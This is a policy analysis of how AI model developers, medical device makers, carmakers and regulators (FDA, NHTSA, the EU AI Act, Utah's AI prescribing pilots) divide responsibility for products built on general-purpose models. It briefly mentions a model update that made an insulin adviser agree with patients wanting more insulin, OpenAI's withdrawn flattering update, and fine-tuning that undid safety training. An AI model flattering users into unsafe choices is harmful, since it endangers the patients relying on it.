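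Developers eventually retire every hosted version of a model. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI gave three months' notice for the preview of GPT-4.5, from 14 April to 14 July 2025.

Such notice periods are too short for many medical devices, though they may suit marketing software. If the insulin company needed six weeks to test a successor model and the FDA's review took 85 days, as UpDoc's did, the company would get clearance after 127 days. With 60 days' notice, it would have no authorised model for the last 67 days. Unless a change control plan already covered the successor, the company would have to switch the adviser off or run it on a model the FDA had not reviewed.

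A company that runs an open model on its own computers can keep using it after the developer retires it. For example, Alibaba released the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, the model family behind Nvidia's early Cosmos-Reason, under the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence does not restrict medical or vehicle use, but it provides the model "as is", without warranties. The company may have to accept a weaker model, and it becomes responsible for securing the model and fixing its faults.

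Hall Render advises companies that depend on an outside model to review their contracts for version control, audit rights, notice of updates, incident response and contingency plans. For the insulin company, a good contract would include:

- a fixed version that the developer may not redirect
- enough notice to test a successor and obtain an FDA decision
- access to the successor throughout that period
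- a summary of every developer test on which the successor did worse
- prompt warnings about dangerous behaviour that other customers report

It is technically possible for developers to give longer notice before retiring a model. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Keeping a model available to customers costs more than storing it, because the developer must reserve computers to run it, but device makers could pay for that. On its own, a small company has little power to insist on any of these terms, but several device makers that use the same model could negotiate together.

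### Three ways to divide the duty

The United States now broadly leaves every duty with the product maker. The advantage is that one company answers for the whole product. It can test the model with its own instructions, documents and filters, and it cannot excuse a failure by pointing to the developer's benchmark scores. But it can only test for problems it thinks of, and companies that use the same model repeat one another's work. If 40 makers each ran 3,000 test conversations on a new version and saw no unsafe reply, each could rule out failure rates above about one in 1,000. If they pooled comparable tests, they could rule out rates above about one in 40,000. Real tests would never pool that neatly because the products differ, and no maker has a duty to share anything.

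Requiring developers to disclose information about their models would put the work on the companies that already have that information. One good account of what changed in an update could help every product maker that uses the model. The European Union already requires developers to give some documentation to companies that build on their models. But a developer cannot foresee every use. It may truthfully report that a model has become friendlier without realising that friendliness is dangerous in an insulin app. Someone must also check that the disclosures are accurate, and a maker that learns of a bad change still needs the right to stay on the old version.

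Certification would go further by having an outside body examine the model itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) considers how lessons from the FDA's regulation of medicine could apply to the oversight of general-purpose models. An examiner with access to the developer's staff and internal tests could investigate tendencies such as flattery more thoroughly than any app company, and a single examination could serve all the developer's customers.

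A certificate for the model would provide little evidence about a particular device, because the device's performance also depends on its prompts, retrieval, safeguards and user interface, as WSGR notes. A certificate for one version would expire with the next update, and product makers might treat it as a reason to test less. The FDA would probably also need a new law, because it says it regulates medical devices, not generative AI as such.

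Certifying the developer's methods would avoid some of these problems. The Consumer Technology Association suggests that if the FDA needs a new way to oversee generative devices, it could look at the federal programme for medical laboratories, which relies on quality control, regular proficiency tests and continuing surveillance. Laboratories can adjust their methods within set procedures. Similarly, a model developer could release new versions without a new certificate each time, provided it kept testing them and reporting what changed. But good procedures do not guarantee a good model, as OpenAI's withdrawn update showed, so product makers would still need to test every version they used.

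The most practical division of responsibility would leave validation with the product maker and give the developer a few firm duties once it agrees to supply a regulated product. The developer would have to keep the agreed version available for a fixed period, announce changes, and report known failures and any decline in its test results. Developers might respond by refusing to supply these makers, as Google already did in its 2025 terms for devices that need clearance. That would push some makers towards open models and leave others without a supplier, so the duties should be light enough for at least some developers to accept. Even light duties would have helped the insulin company, which could have kept the old version running while it found out why the new one agreed with patients who wanted more insulin.

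## How the European Union divides responsibility

The European Union's 2024 AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the products built on them. In principle, the developer is responsible for the model and the product maker for the finished product. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that train the models. Private certification companies called notified bodies assess most medical devices above the lowest risk class, and national approval authorities assess cars.

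### What the model developer owes

Article 53 of the AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The developer must document the model's design, training and test results, and give this documentation to the AI Office or a national AI authority on request. The developer must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

Companies that build on the model get less detailed documents, which must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for a product maker to meet its own legal duties. An annex to the Act lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, the size of input it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not include test results. The developer must keep the documents up to date, but no item on the list requires it to report what got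 worse in a new version.

Developers that sign the transparency chapter of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 also promise to answer product makers' reasonable follow-up questions, normally within 14 days. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the whole code, and Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so a carmaker that uses Grok cannot rely on the 14-day promise. Most open models are exempt from the documentation duties. If the insulin company switched to a small open model so that nobody could retire the model, the company might lose its right to the documents.

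Article 55 adds duties for developers of the most capable models, those that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, including with hostile prompts, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The code of practice names four risks that developers must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The list does not include a tendency to agree with diabetic patients, though a developer might find this while testing for manipulation.

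### When responsibility moves to the product maker

The AI Act applies its strictest product rules only to "high-risk" systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment before sale. Under Article 25, a company that gives a general system a new, high-risk purpose takes over the legal duties for the resulting system. For example, a company that turned a general chatbot into an insulin adviser would take over those duties.

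The chatbot's original maker must then help. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 to specify that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original maker does not have to provide any of this if it has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Google's 2025 terms, which barred uses that need clearance from a device regulator, come close to such a statement.

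Another paragraph of Article 25 requires a maker that buys a model as a component and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus made breaches punishable by fines and added the words "AI model", which removes any doubt that the paragraph covers model developers. The paragraph has no opt-out, although a developer can decline to sell. It would give the insulin company a legal basis for much of the contract it needs, but it does not mention keeping an old version available and will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

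A product maker that fine-tunes a model can also become the provider of a new general-purpose model, with its own duties under Article 53. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggests that this happens when the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (pieces of words) the model processes. Fine-tuning leaves N unchanged, so the test mostly compares amounts of text. If the developer trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is 5 trillion. Suppose the insulin company fine-tunes on 20,000 sample conversations of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times. That makes 60 million tokens, about 80,000 times too few to count.

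Almost no device maker will cross that threshold, and one that did would have to document only its own modification. But the amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its behaviour has changed. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples could undo much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The threshold is therefore reasonable for deciding who writes the model's documentation, but a lightly fine-tuned model may no longer behave as its developer described.

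### The insulin adviser under European device law

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017 also depends on the maker's intended purpose, but unlike American law, it has no general exclusion for software that supports doctors' decisions. As the Commission explains in a reform proposal circulated by the Council of the EU, the law sorts devices into four classes by purpose and risk, and the class determines whether the maker must involve a notified body. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to III, the highest class, if it could cause death or irreversible harm. On a plain reading, the adviser belongs in class III because too much insulin can kill.

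A national authority designates each notified body, but the manufacturer chooses which one to use and pays its fees. The notified body examines the manufacturer's quality system and technical documentation, including the risk analysis, software tests and clinical evidence. It reads the documentation for every class III device, but for most class IIb devices it may read a representative sample from each group. If the evidence is good enough, the notified body issues a certificate that lasts up to five years, and the manufacturer puts the CE mark on the product. The notified body audits the manufacturer at least once a year, and its suppliers where appropriate. For a class III device, the manufacturer needs the notified body's approval for any change that could affect safety or performance. An unannounced update by the model developer would cause the same problem as in the United States.

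Because a notified body must assess the adviser, it is also a high-risk AI system under the AI Act, which will add requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Much of this resembles what device makers already do. The rule on training data is the hardest to apply, because the maker must show that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the device's purpose. The insulin company can show this for its 20,000 conversations but not for the developer's 15 trillion tokens.

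The same notified body will check both sets of requirements in one assessment. Under the Omnibus, it can use its existing designation to do this if an authority has confirmed that it has the necessary independence and expertise, but it must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Applicants have to specify which types of AI they can assess, and generative systems, including those built on general-purpose models, have their own code. A notified body that has assessed only software for reading scans should therefore have to show that it understands chatbots before it can certify one.

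### A certified device with a language model

A notified body has already certified at least one product built around a language model. Prof. Valmed is a chatbot that helps health professionals with diagnosis and treatment. VDE (2025), a German technology association, announced in April 2025 that Prof. Valmed was the first AI tool for clinical decision support to be certified in class IIb. VDE's experts had worked with the company on the project, so the announcement is not independent. According to heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*, the language model searches a database of validated medical sources and answers with references. Tandem Health's *Tandems Coding Assistant is now MDR Class IIa certified* describes a later product, for clinical documentation, as the second based on a language model to be certified in class II.

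The assessment of Prof. Valmed covered only device law, because the AI Act's high-risk requirements did not yet apply. For a class IIb device, that means assessing the quality system and the technical documentation, including evidence on clinical performance and software safety. It is much harder to find out how the notified body tested the chatbot's answers and how many errors it accepted, because European law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for class III and implantable devices. The FDA's summary of the UpDoc review, though sparse, gave the public more information.

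The two products also show that the European and American regulatory systems draw their boundaries differently. Prof. Valmed's model writes the medical answer itself, and the doctor's judgement is the only check before it reaches the patient. The FDA has apparently not yet authorised such a device, though a similar American tool might not need authorisation if it met the criteria for excluded decision support.

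### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union delayed the high-risk duties because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. The table gives the timetable as of December 2026.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to fine those developers |
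| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply; the Commission must have decided which duties on products overlap enough to be cut back |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for medical devices, a year later than first planned |

A device on sale before August 2028 is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch early and change as little as possible. A maker that rents its model may be unable to avoid changes, because the developer will eventually retire the version the device uses. If replacing the model counts as a significant change, which seems likely for a device like Prof. Valmed, the exemption will not last long for such products.

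Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the Union has only given itself more time. That is a fair description of the delay, but the amendments to Article 25 are more substantial, at least for companies that build on someone else's model.

The most contested question was whether medical devices should stay under the AI Act's direct control. The Act lists product laws in two groups, Section A and Section B. Its high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, which includes medical devices. For products in Section B, which includes cars, the Commission has to add similar requirements to the product's own law. On 26 March 2026, according to Medical Device Network, the European Parliament voted by a large majority to move medical devices to Section B. The national governments in the Council wanted the AI Act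 to keep applying alongside medical device law. Their position prevailed in the final negotiations, according to MedTech Europe, which represents device companies, and only machinery moved to Section B.

MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that detects cancer in tissue samples. Device law already requires its maker to prove clinical validity and monitor safety, and the industry group argues that a separate procedure for the AI would repeat this work without better protecting patients. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) replies that devices in Section B would keep the label "high-risk" but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations, and that copying the AI Act's requirements into device law would not close the gap.

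The AI Act already provides for a single assessment by one notified body, which avoids the two full procedures that the industry rightly considers wasteful. For a device built on a bought-in model, the better reason to keep the link between the AI Act and device law is Article 25, which requires a written agreement between the device maker and the model developer. Device law requires makers to control their suppliers, but it does not oblige a model developer to give them anything. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit duties in the AI Act, including those in Article 25, if device law offers equal protection. Device law has no equivalent to the written agreement, so the Commission should keep that requirement.

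The dispute has moved to the reform of device law that the Commission proposed in December 2025. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that the proposal would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI. In June 2026 governments still had work to do before they could agree a position, according to EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report* (2026). The Parliament's health committee has since adopted its position, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament will vote in December. Medical devices will remain in Section A for now, even after that vote, because the Parliament and the Council must still agree on a text.

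### How Europe approves a car

A carmaker needs type approval from a national authority, such as Germany's KBA or the Dutch RDW, before it can sell a new model in the European Union. In the United States, the carmaker can certify the model itself. For EU approval, a testing organisation examines sample vehicles and documents, the authority approves the type, and the carmaker certifies that each car it builds matches the approved type. Approval from one EU country is normally valid in all the others.

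The authority keeps some control over later software. United Nations Regulation No. 156, which the European Union applies, requires a carmaker to have an audited process for managing updates and to check whether each one affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the carmaker must have the approval extended before it installs the update. A release like Waymo's of August 2025 would at least have required this check. But the carmaker makes the first judgement, and an engineer who did not expect the release to change how the cars behaved around stopped school buses might not have seen a reason to involve the authority.

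The AI Act hardly applies to driving systems directly, because vehicle law is in Section B. When the Commission writes new vehicle rules, it must take into account the Act's high-risk requirements for the system itself, such as accuracy and human oversight, but not Article 25. No European law therefore obliges Nvidia or Alibaba to sign an agreement with a carmaker about the model inside its driving system. Under Article 53, the carmaker still gets some documentation if the model counts as general-purpose.

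Under the Omnibus, AI that only provides user assistance unrelated to safety is not a safety component. A car's voice assistant that adjusts the heating is therefore not high-risk, and the AI Act's lighter rules apply, such as the duty to make clear that people are talking to a machine. But AI whose failure would endanger people is a safety component. If an authority decided that this included an assistant that tells drivers the car can manage the motorway alone, that assistant would become high-risk and fall under Section B. Most of the AI Act would then no longer apply to it, and vehicle law has no specific test for conversation.

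### The United Nations rules on automated driving

Much of European vehicle law comes from a United Nations forum where governments agree on common technical rules. On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a regulation for countries that use type approval and a global technical regulation that also suits countries where carmakers certify their own vehicles.

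Both first require the manufacturer to have a safety management system, with documented processes for finding hazards, assigning responsibility, controlling changes and learning from incidents throughout the life of the driving system. UN News (2026) reports that these systems must be audited and that test environments, including simulators, must meet strict credibility criteria. The manufacturer then writes a safety case for the vehicle. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it must support the case with virtual, track and road tests, and keep monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use.

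The rules contain few fixed tests. According to a session report carried by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail criteria. This approach suits a learned system, because no list of tests could cover every street. But the result depends heavily on the assessor, because a carmaker that understands its system far better than the authority does can write a persuasive but flawed safety case. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

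Because the United States voted for the global technical regulation, the 1998 agreement behind it obliges the country to put the text through its own rule-making process, though not to adopt the result. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the text emphasises the safety case instead of one bright-line measure of performance. This will be awkward for NHTSA, because American law requires objective standards. NHTSA could more easily adopt the track tests and reporting rules than the safety case, unless Congress passes a bill that requires a safety case.

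### Whether the two layers meet

From August 2028, a notified body will have the legal power to demand full access to the data used to train and test a high-risk system, where its task requires it. It can also ask for the trained model, including its weights, if every other reasonable check proves insufficient. If it finds the training data inadequate, the system must be retrained before the maker can apply again.

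But the notified body exercises these powers over its client, the device maker. The insulin company does not have the developer's data or the model's weights, and it cannot retrain the model from scratch. The written agreement under Article 25 could pass the notified body's request on to the developer, but the Act leaves the two companies to settle how much access is necessary, and a large developer might prefer to lose a small customer rather than grant that access.

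The AI Office can demand the developer's technical file, question its staff and test the model directly, but the Act gives a notified body no right to ask the Office for what it has learned. One reason is confidentiality, since notified bodies are private companies that also work for other clients. They already have a legal duty to protect trade secrets, however, so confidentiality is a stronger reason to handle the information carefully than to withhold it. The FDA's proposed master file would avoid this problem because the same agency would read the developer's secrets and decide on the device.

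If a public authority investigating a high-risk device after sale cannot finish its work because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. The information may help explain an injury, but it comes too late to inform the decision to certify the device. Vehicle approval authorities cannot make such a request for driving systems, because the provision does not apply to products in Section B. They have to rely on what the carmaker obtained from its supplier.

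Better access would solve only part of the problem, because the AI Office may not have the information a device assessor needs. Its work on the most capable models concentrates on catastrophic risks, and tests on biological weapons would not show how often the model gives in to a patient who wants more insulin. The developer's ordinary test results would be more useful, and Article 53 already requires developers to record them for the authorities. As technology develops, the Commission can amend the list of documents that product makers receive, without new legislation. If it added test results and known declines in performance between versions, the insulin company could pass them to its notified body before the device went on sale.

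## Disputes between authorities over who is in charge

European law deliberately assigns the model and the product to different authorities. American law divides authority by older categories, such as medical devices and the doctors who use them, or cars and their drivers. When a general-purpose model in a device or car does part of the doctor's or driver's work, it belongs to both categories.

### Medical devices and the practice of medicine

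The FDA regulates devices, while the states decide who may practise medicine. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA may not interfere with a health care practitioner who prescribes or uses a legally marketed device for a patient. The Act also requires that a prescription come from a practitioner licensed to administer the drug. The division is simple for a scanner, because the FDA clears the machine and the state licenses the radiologist, but it is much less simple for software that questions the patient and then authorises the drug.

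Utah has tested this boundary with several pilots. The first, with Doctronic, began in January 2026. The software can renew a prescription for up to 90 days but cannot start a drug or change a dose. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software then checks a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, other medicines and whether the drug still works. According to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the 190 drugs it can renew include blood thinners.

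In October 2026 Nolla Health began a pilot that goes further, because its app issues first prescriptions. Adults with mild or moderate acne fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and the app can then prescribe a topical treatment, but not pills. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

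Both pilots reduce human review in stages. The table draws on the Utah Department of Commerce's description of Doctronic's pilot in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) and on ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

| Stage | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, first prescriptions for acne |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy | Two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients |
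| 2 | A physician reviews each renewal soon after the AI issues it | A physician reviews every case at least weekly, for up to 500 patients |
| 3 | Physicians check random samples | A physician checks 10 percent of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor |

Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval to advance. If none of 100 patients had a serious adverse event, that would rule out only rates above about 3 percent. That may be acceptable for an acne cream, which seldom causes serious harm, but a similar test would be much weaker evidence for a blood thinner. Doctronic's agreement originally let the whole list of drugs advance after 250 prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs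 250 prescriptions of its own, and the state has removed two drugs from the list. Even 250 renewals without a dangerous error would rule out only dangerous-error rates above about 1.2 percent.

Some of the strongest objections to Doctronic's pilot came from inside the state government. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend it. They had learned of the pilot only after it went live, and they argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgement because a patient who keeps renewing may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This addressed the immediate safety concern but not the board's objection to the later stages. The state has since set up a working group with the board, and KSL reports that board members helped develop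 the Nolla pilot.

The results so far are encouraging but limited. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the state knew of no serious safety incidents, and that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate risk at worst. Outside testers found possible weaknesses when users tried to manipulate the system. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system broadly agreed with physicians over the first five months, but the sample was small and the reviewing physicians were Doctronic's own. The state has ordered an independent review.

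Doctronic's executives regard the renewals as part of the practice of medicine, which would leave their regulation to the state. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, told IT Brief UK that this could be right because the system functions as a practitioner, but he added that the FDA has said it can treat AI as a device when it diagnoses, treats or prevents disease. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that the pilot meets the definition of a device in FDA guidance. Public Citizen, a consumer group, quotes a New England Journal of Medicine article that reaches much the same conclusion.

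Bressman's reading is the better one, and Utah's documents support it. The state has not made the software a practitioner. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, commits the state only to not enforcing certain licensing rules. Doctronic must still obey federal law and obtain any federal permits it needs. The state office also says its pilots do not interfere with the FDA's authority over software and devices. Nolla's position looks weaker still, because its app analyses photographs of a patient's face for a medical purpose, which the FDA treats as processing a medical image.

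Utah addresses the rule about licensed prescribers by having a licensed physician named on every renewal. But under the agreement, the state will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that the AI handled, even if the physician never dealt with the patient. In the later stages, the named physician may not have seen the case before the drug is dispensed.

The FDA has said very little. When Bressman wrote in April 2026, the agency had not commented publicly on Utah's pilot, and Doctronic said it had not communicated with the agency. In July 2026 an FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots, but did not say whether Doctronic needed authorisation. The agency does not appear to have commented on Nolla. Schiller compared an FDA decision to hold off with the federal government's treatment of medical marijuana,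 which some states allow but federal law still forbids. Such an arrangement seems fragile, because a new FDA commissioner could reverse it without any change in the law.

Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, according to the Associated Press, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed formal licences for AI medical services. Pennsylvania, by contrast, sued an AI company in May 2026 over a chatbot that imitated a doctor. Payne (2026) reports in *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight* that the state considers this the unlicensed practice of medicine. Illinois went further in August 2025 with a law that forbids licensed therapists to let AI communicate directly with clients in therapy. Limbic's telephone therapist, which the FDA admitted to its TEMPO pilot, would probably be illegal there even with a clinician overseeing it, because the FDA's decision not to enforce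 device law does not override a state's rules on who may give therapy.

The Healthy Technology Act, a bill in Congress, would require AI prescribing software to have the FDA's authorisation as a device. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* notes that state law would also have to let the software prescribe the drug. The bill had not left committee when Bressman wrote in April. Slides from the State of Utah sketch a similar division between federal and state authorities, in which the FDA would evaluate a model's training and the state would then monitor a "digital residency", like the supervised years of a new doctor. That plan is sensible, but it depends on the FDA agreeing to take part. Meanwhile, Utah is asking outside experts to help it evaluate about 40 more proposals.

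### Health records and advertising claims

Two other federal bodies have authority that overlaps with the FDA's. The first is the health department's technology office, long known as ONC, which certifies software for electronic health records. Under a rule it issued in January 2024, a company that supplies a predictive tool with certified records software must let users see 31 facts about the tool, including what data it was trained on and how well it performed in outside tests. The rule applies whether or not the tool is a medical device.

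The two bodies can treat the same kind of product differently. The FDA considers software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to be a device, and in April 2024 it authorised one such product, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore. But hospitals had already been using a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of records software, for years without FDA clearance. That model missed about two-thirds of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. Under the technology office's rule, hospitals could expect to see how the tool had been tested, but the office does not decide whether a tool works well enough to use.

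ONC presented its rule as a complement to the FDA's work, and the two fit together fairly well. A tool for doctors falls outside the definition of a device only if the doctor can review the basis for its advice, and the 31 facts disclosed under ONC's rule supply some of what the doctor would need. Software companies complained of duplication and of the work of compiling the information. In December 2025, ONC proposed removing these disclosure requirements as part of a larger deregulation. Without them, hospitals would have to negotiate for the same details about any tool that the FDA does not review. A records company that had built its tool on another developer's model would also have less reason to ask that developer for the details.

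The second body is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against deceptive claims about almost any product. A 1971 agreement gives the FTC the lead on most device advertising and the FDA the lead on device labels. In 2015 the FTC acted against the sellers of MelApp and Mole Detective, phone apps that supposedly assessed the risk of skin cancer from a photograph. The settlements barred the sellers from making such claims without evidence from human clinical testing. The FTC did not have to establish that the apps were medical devices, which made its case simpler than the FDA's would have been. One commissioner dissented, arguing that the majority demanded too much proof and could keep useful information from consumers.

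States have similar powers. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a generative tool for summarising patients' conditions. The company had advertised a rate of severe "hallucinations", or invented statements, of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate, and the company denied wrongdoing. By the rule used earlier for test conversations, Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to support the advertised rate.

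The FDA and the FTC have had little dispute over jurisdiction here. The FTC can act in some cases where the FDA does not, but only if a company makes a claim. A company that says its chatbot is not intended for diagnosis, as OpenAI says of ChatGPT Health, gives the FTC little to disprove. The FTC can ask whether an advertised accuracy figure is true, but it cannot require a company to measure accuracy.

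### Vehicle design and the rules of the road

NHTSA regulates vehicle design and performance, while the states license drivers, register cars and write traffic law. Under the Safety Act, once a federal standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, states may not enforce a different standard for it. No federal standard covers how well an automated driving system drives, so this provision does not stop states from setting their own conditions.

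Automation blurs this division too. A law that requires drivers to stop for a school bus is clearly a traffic law when a person is driving, but when software is driving, it becomes a requirement on the software's performance, which is NHTSA's area.

California has gone furthest in using its powers, and its long dispute with Tesla tested two of them. In July 2022 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", since neither system could drive without supervision. The DMV could threaten Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California. Tesla replied that it told drivers to stay attentive, that the DMV had known about the names for years without objecting, and that the case infringed its freedom of speech.

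In December 2025, after an administrative judge ruled against Tesla, California's DMV gave the company 60 days to correct its marketing or have its licence to sell cars there suspended for 30 days. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it would not suspend the licence. Tesla has since sued to overturn the finding that it had misled customers.

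In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation, covering about 2.9 million cars, into whether the same product, Full Self-Driving (FSD), broke traffic laws, such as by running red lights. In 2024 it had also written to Tesla about social media posts suggesting that drivers need not pay attention, but unlike the DMV it could not threaten Tesla's sales licence. The two authorities did not contradict each other, because the DMV examined Tesla's claims to buyers and NHTSA examined how the cars behaved. A voice assistant that tells a driver the car can manage the motorway alone would concern the DMV as a misleading claim and NHTSA as a possible defect.

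The dispute over permits depends on how much the human does. California requires a permit to test or operate a vehicle that can drive itself without active supervision. Tesla told the DMV that FSD, as sold to customers, is a Level 2 system whose driver must always supervise, and so needs no permit. This resembles a chatbot developer's claim that its product has no medical purpose, but California could also compare Tesla's claim with its advertisements. When Tesla began carrying passengers in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2025, it kept an employee in the driver's seat and used a state permit for ordinary chauffeured cars. To remove that employee, it would need further permits from the DMV and the commission that regulates passenger services.

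Such permits let a state stop a fleet quickly, a power NHTSA mostly lacks. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits 22 days later, partly because it believed the company had withheld video. Cruise recalled its software the following month. In 2026 California used a similar power to bar Waymo's robotaxis from state freeways.

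Carmakers argue that different conditions in 50 states would make a national service unworkable, and that states lack the engineers to judge driving software. The second argument is fair for many states, but it would be more persuasive if NHTSA had its own test. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill, also called the SELF DRIVE Act, that would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated driving systems but let them keep control of licensing and traffic law. The Senate did not pass it, and the division of authority between the states and the federal government has stayed largely the same. Since July 2026 California police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, which moves the state a little closer to regulating the software.

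### Cars that monitor the driver's health

The FDA's and NHTSA's responsibilities overlap for cars that monitor their drivers' health, but there is no public record so far of both agencies claiming authority over such a car or both refusing responsibility for one. Companies have mostly avoided the legal questions this overlap raises by not offering features that would make the car a medical product.

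In 2011, Ford demonstrated a system that read out a driver's glucose level from a Medtronic monitor through the car's voice controls. Ford also worked on a seat that measured heart rhythm, but neither became a standard feature. Many cars now use cameras to detect drowsiness or distraction, but makers present them as safety features, not as tests for a sleep disorder, so they look like ordinary vehicle equipment.

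Breath alcohol testers are the closest thing to a product the two agencies share. The FDA classifies them as medical devices because their readings help diagnose intoxication. NHTSA also tests some models and publishes a list of those that meet its specifications for police and workplace use. The agencies assess the same instrument for different purposes, and neither has had to defer to the other.

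Responsibility for a car with a built-in alcohol sensor would be harder to divide between NHTSA and the FDA. In 2021 Congress directed NHTSA to require technology in new cars that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. NHTSA missed the November 2024 deadline for the rule. Since 2008 it has worked with carmakers on sensors that would measure alcohol in a driver's breath or through the skin. The FDA could classify such a sensor as a medical device by the reasoning it applies to breath testers, but it does not appear to have done so. NHTSA is the natural lead because the sensor is meant to stop a car rather than treat a patient.

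Suppose instead that a carmaker sold a system that detects a heart attack and steers the car to the roadside. Detecting the heart attack looks like a medical device function, and stopping the car is vehicle performance. The FDA and NHTSA could reasonably want different settings. A more sensitive detector would miss fewer heart attacks, which would matter most to the FDA, but would also stop more healthy drivers in traffic, which would matter most to NHTSA. If a million cars each made two trips a day, one false alarm per 100,000 trips would cause 20 unnecessary stops a day. Within the FDA, an office decides which part of the agency leads on products that combine a drug and a device. No equivalent office decides between the FDA and NHTSA, so the carmaker would have to negotiate with each.

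A product that neither agency examines is easier to imagine. For example, a driver with diabetes might tell the car's assistant that they feel shaky, and the assistant might reply that they are probably tired. The FDA would clearly have authority over the same reply from the insulin adviser, but it would probably not treat the car's assistant as a device, because the carmaker did not sell it for medical use. NHTSA could act only if the reply amounted to a safety defect, and it might never learn of the conversation.

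### Federal override of state AI law

Where federal agencies have not acted, state law is often the only law that applies, so a general federal override of state AI laws would affect medicine and cars even if it didn't mention them. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against what the administration considers burdensome state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to list them. It also directed the FTC to explain when federal law on deception overrides state rules that require an AI model to alter truthful output. The order also put some states' federal broadband money at risk.

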